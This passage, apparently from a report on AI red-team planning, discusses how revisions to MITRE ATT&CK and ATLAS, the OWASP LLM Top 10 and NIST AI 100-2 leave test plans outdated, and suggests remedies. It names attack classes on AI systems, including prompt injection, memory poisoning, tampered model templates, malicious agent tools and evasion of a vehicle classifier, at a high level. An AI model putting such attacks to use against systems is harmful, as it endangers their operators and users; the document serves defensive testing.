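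The identifier TA0005, which had belonged to Defense Evasion, was reassigned to Stealth. Alerts already stored in Elastic's software kept the old meaning, so a search for TA0005 can return alerts for both tactics. Identifiers are usually safer than names for tracing an old plan, but a team should also record the edition because an identifier's meaning can change.

D3 Security expects well-organized teams to finish the changes in a "sprint", a work period that usually lasts a few weeks at most. It sells software that does some of this work, so its estimate isn't independent. It also concedes that "no adversary changed their behavior on April 28", so all this effort went into relabeling.

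Most of the work came from reorganizing the catalog rather than adding to it. Elastic tells customers they don't need to remap anything for the techniques new in version 19. Version 20, released on October 13, kept the same 15 tactics in the main part of ATT&CK and raised the number of techniques and sub-techniques there from 697 to 706, or about 1%.

ATLAS is a younger catalog and is growing much faster, so it can't simply copy ATT&CK's schedule. But MITRE could add new attacks to ATLAS every month and save renaming and merging entries for one or two releases a year, each with a crosswalk from the old entries to the new ones. Testers would hear about new attacks early without relabeling their plans every month.

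### OWASP's lists

OWASP revises less often. It published its first list of risks for applications built on language models in 2023 and its second in November 2024. The third, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), followed 21 months later, in August 2026. OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025, so it could address agents without changing the older list.

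AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an unofficial summary, reports that only three categories stayed unchanged between the list's first two editions. Because editions were far apart, users had to deal with more changes at once.

For the 2026 edition of its top ten list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. The experts put prompt injection first for the third edition in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten by number of incidents alone.

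OWASP attributes the low number of public prompt injection incidents to companies' hard work to prevent them. This is plausible, but the number could also be low because the risk is lower than experts think, or because victims don't realize how an attacker got in. Whatever the reason, a catalog that requires many public incidents before listing an attack could leave out the one experts worry about most.

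Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that security teams use the list as a checklist for red teaming. The list is a reasonable place to start, and its 2026 edition links its risks to ATLAS and NIST documents. But its ten broad categories stay current partly because they leave out so much detail. For example, a tester wouldn't know from the name "prompt injection" to check what an assistant has saved to memory.

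### Can a list of attackers' goals absorb new attacks?

A third view is that a catalog organized by attackers' goals needs little revision, because the goals change much more slowly than the methods. ATLAS, for example, has gone from 12 tactics to 16 since early 2022, but ATT&CK already listed all four of the added goals.

ATT&CK provides some support for this view. Version 19 added a technique called Generate Content, which covers material that an attacker writes by hand, gets from someone else or produces with AI. Because the entry describes the behavior rather than the tool, it won't need to change whenever a better AI model comes out.

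Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse onto ATT&CK. The account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and for 482 of its narrower entries. Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to map, so they may not be typical. Even so, ATT&CK covered much of what these people did with AI tools that are newer than the catalog.

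Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* concludes that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes attackers who use AI dangerous, and it points to AI's ability to chain many parts of an attack together. A list of techniques would not distinguish an attacker who works by hand from one who uses the same techniques but has an AI system run most of the operation.

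Both examples are about attackers who use AI. A harder test for this view is an attack on an AI system that needed a new entry, such as tampering with the templates packaged with a model. If the attacker wants the model to give false answers, the old classification covers the attack as an integrity violation, a category that has been in NIST AI 100-2 since the 2023 draft.

That doesn't help the tester much, because the goal alone doesn't point a team to the templates, while the new entry does. Lists of goals also need occasional revision, as when NIST added abuse to its list in January 2024.

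Goals are a better basis for testing the consequences of an attack. OWASP advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. A test team could make the same assumption, take over the assistant's decisions, try to send email and change files, and record which actions the surrounding system allows.

The result would apply whether the attacker got in through a document, a saved memory, an altered template or a route that nobody has published yet. But it wouldn't reveal a tool with hidden behavior in its own code.

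### A newer list doesn't make the tests deeper

MITRE's own work on ATT&CK shows that "covering" a technique can mean little. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a common type of chart in which a technique turns green once a security team has a detection rule for it. But attackers can often carry out the same technique in several ways, which Feffer calls implementations. For example, they can schedule a task on a Windows computer by typing a command or by editing the registry directly, and a rule that catches one may miss the other.

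Feffer's measure, implementation coverage, is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect. If a hypothetical technique has eight and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, even though the chart is green. Feffer also scores how hard each rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity.

MITRE has applied the method to 144 public detection rules for Windows and to the behavior of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. According to the summary in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in implementation coverage and rule quality.

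Independent research suggests the same. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared rules from three commercial products and one public collection. It examined 37 threats that at least two of the products could detect, and found that products covering the same technique didn't consistently cover the same threats. It also found that many techniques can't be turned into detection rules, so complete coverage isn't a sensible target.

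These studies are about detecting ordinary intrusions, not testing AI systems, but the same problem applies to a test plan. A team could mark evasion of the vehicle classifier as covered after trying one painted pattern in good light. It would learn nothing about decoys, other patterns or a light aimed at the camera, yet its plan would look the same as one from a team that had tried them all.

A newer edition can make this worse. A team with 20 days to test ten attacks can spend two days on each, but only 1.3 days if it adds five attacks and gets no more time. The new editions add little for the classifier, so the extra days would probably be better spent on harder evasion tests.

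### What can a team do about an old plan?

The easiest remedy is for the team to record the version and date of the edition the plan is based on and save a copy of the file, which takes a few minutes. This doesn't find any new attacks, but it lets a later reader work out what the plan left out. ATT&CK's archive makes this easy for teams that use ATT&CK, and the reuse of TA0005 shows what can go wrong without a recorded version.

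The next step is to review, before each test event, what has changed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried this with its own ATT&CK projects, most of which depend on a particular version, according to its *ATT&CK Sync*. The center's *ATT&CK Sync Hands-on Demonstration* (2023) says keeping up with two releases a year had created "churn and tedious work".

ATT&CK Sync, the Center's remedy, shows what changed between any two versions. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes a related tool that flags any entry used in a project if the entry's identifier, name, description or defenses have changed. The Center says the tools save time, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how much.

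A similar tool for ATLAS would detect when MITRE has broadened an old entry, such as the one that now covers every tool an agent can call. Without one, a team can compare the old and new data files itself, although the format change in 2026 makes this harder.

For a plan from September 2025, the team would have about 47 new entries to read. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 12 hours and turn up one missing test for the classifier and five for the assistant. Building the tests would take longer, so the team has to do the review early enough to get permission for steps such as connecting a malicious tool.

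A test team can find attacks that neither catalog lists yet by searching recent papers. Skimming the titles of the 2,806 papers that Waseda's program collected in a year would take about two working days at 20 seconds each, plus the time to read the promising ones. The team could save time by searching only for attacks on its own kind of system. Security companies' blogs are also worth checking, because the first description of poisoned agent tools came from a company.

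Each edition of NIST AI 100-2 draws on a much more thorough version of this search, which has let it list attacks that had no known victims. No military program appears to have published results from searching papers before a test.

The last remedy is to reserve time for attacks outside the list. Two days of a ten-day test would be a reasonable start, though that would leave only eight for planned tests. This work needs people who can devise attacks, and its results are hard to compare between systems. The OpenClaw cases suggest that it can turn up something new, but nobody appears to have measured how often a day or two would be enough.

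The plan should set the time, people and limits for this work without naming the attacks. Officials can then approve the plan in advance, and the team can try an attack published the week before without asking to change it. If an attack works, the team can add it to the fixed tests for the next event and, where secrecy rules allow, report it to MITRE.
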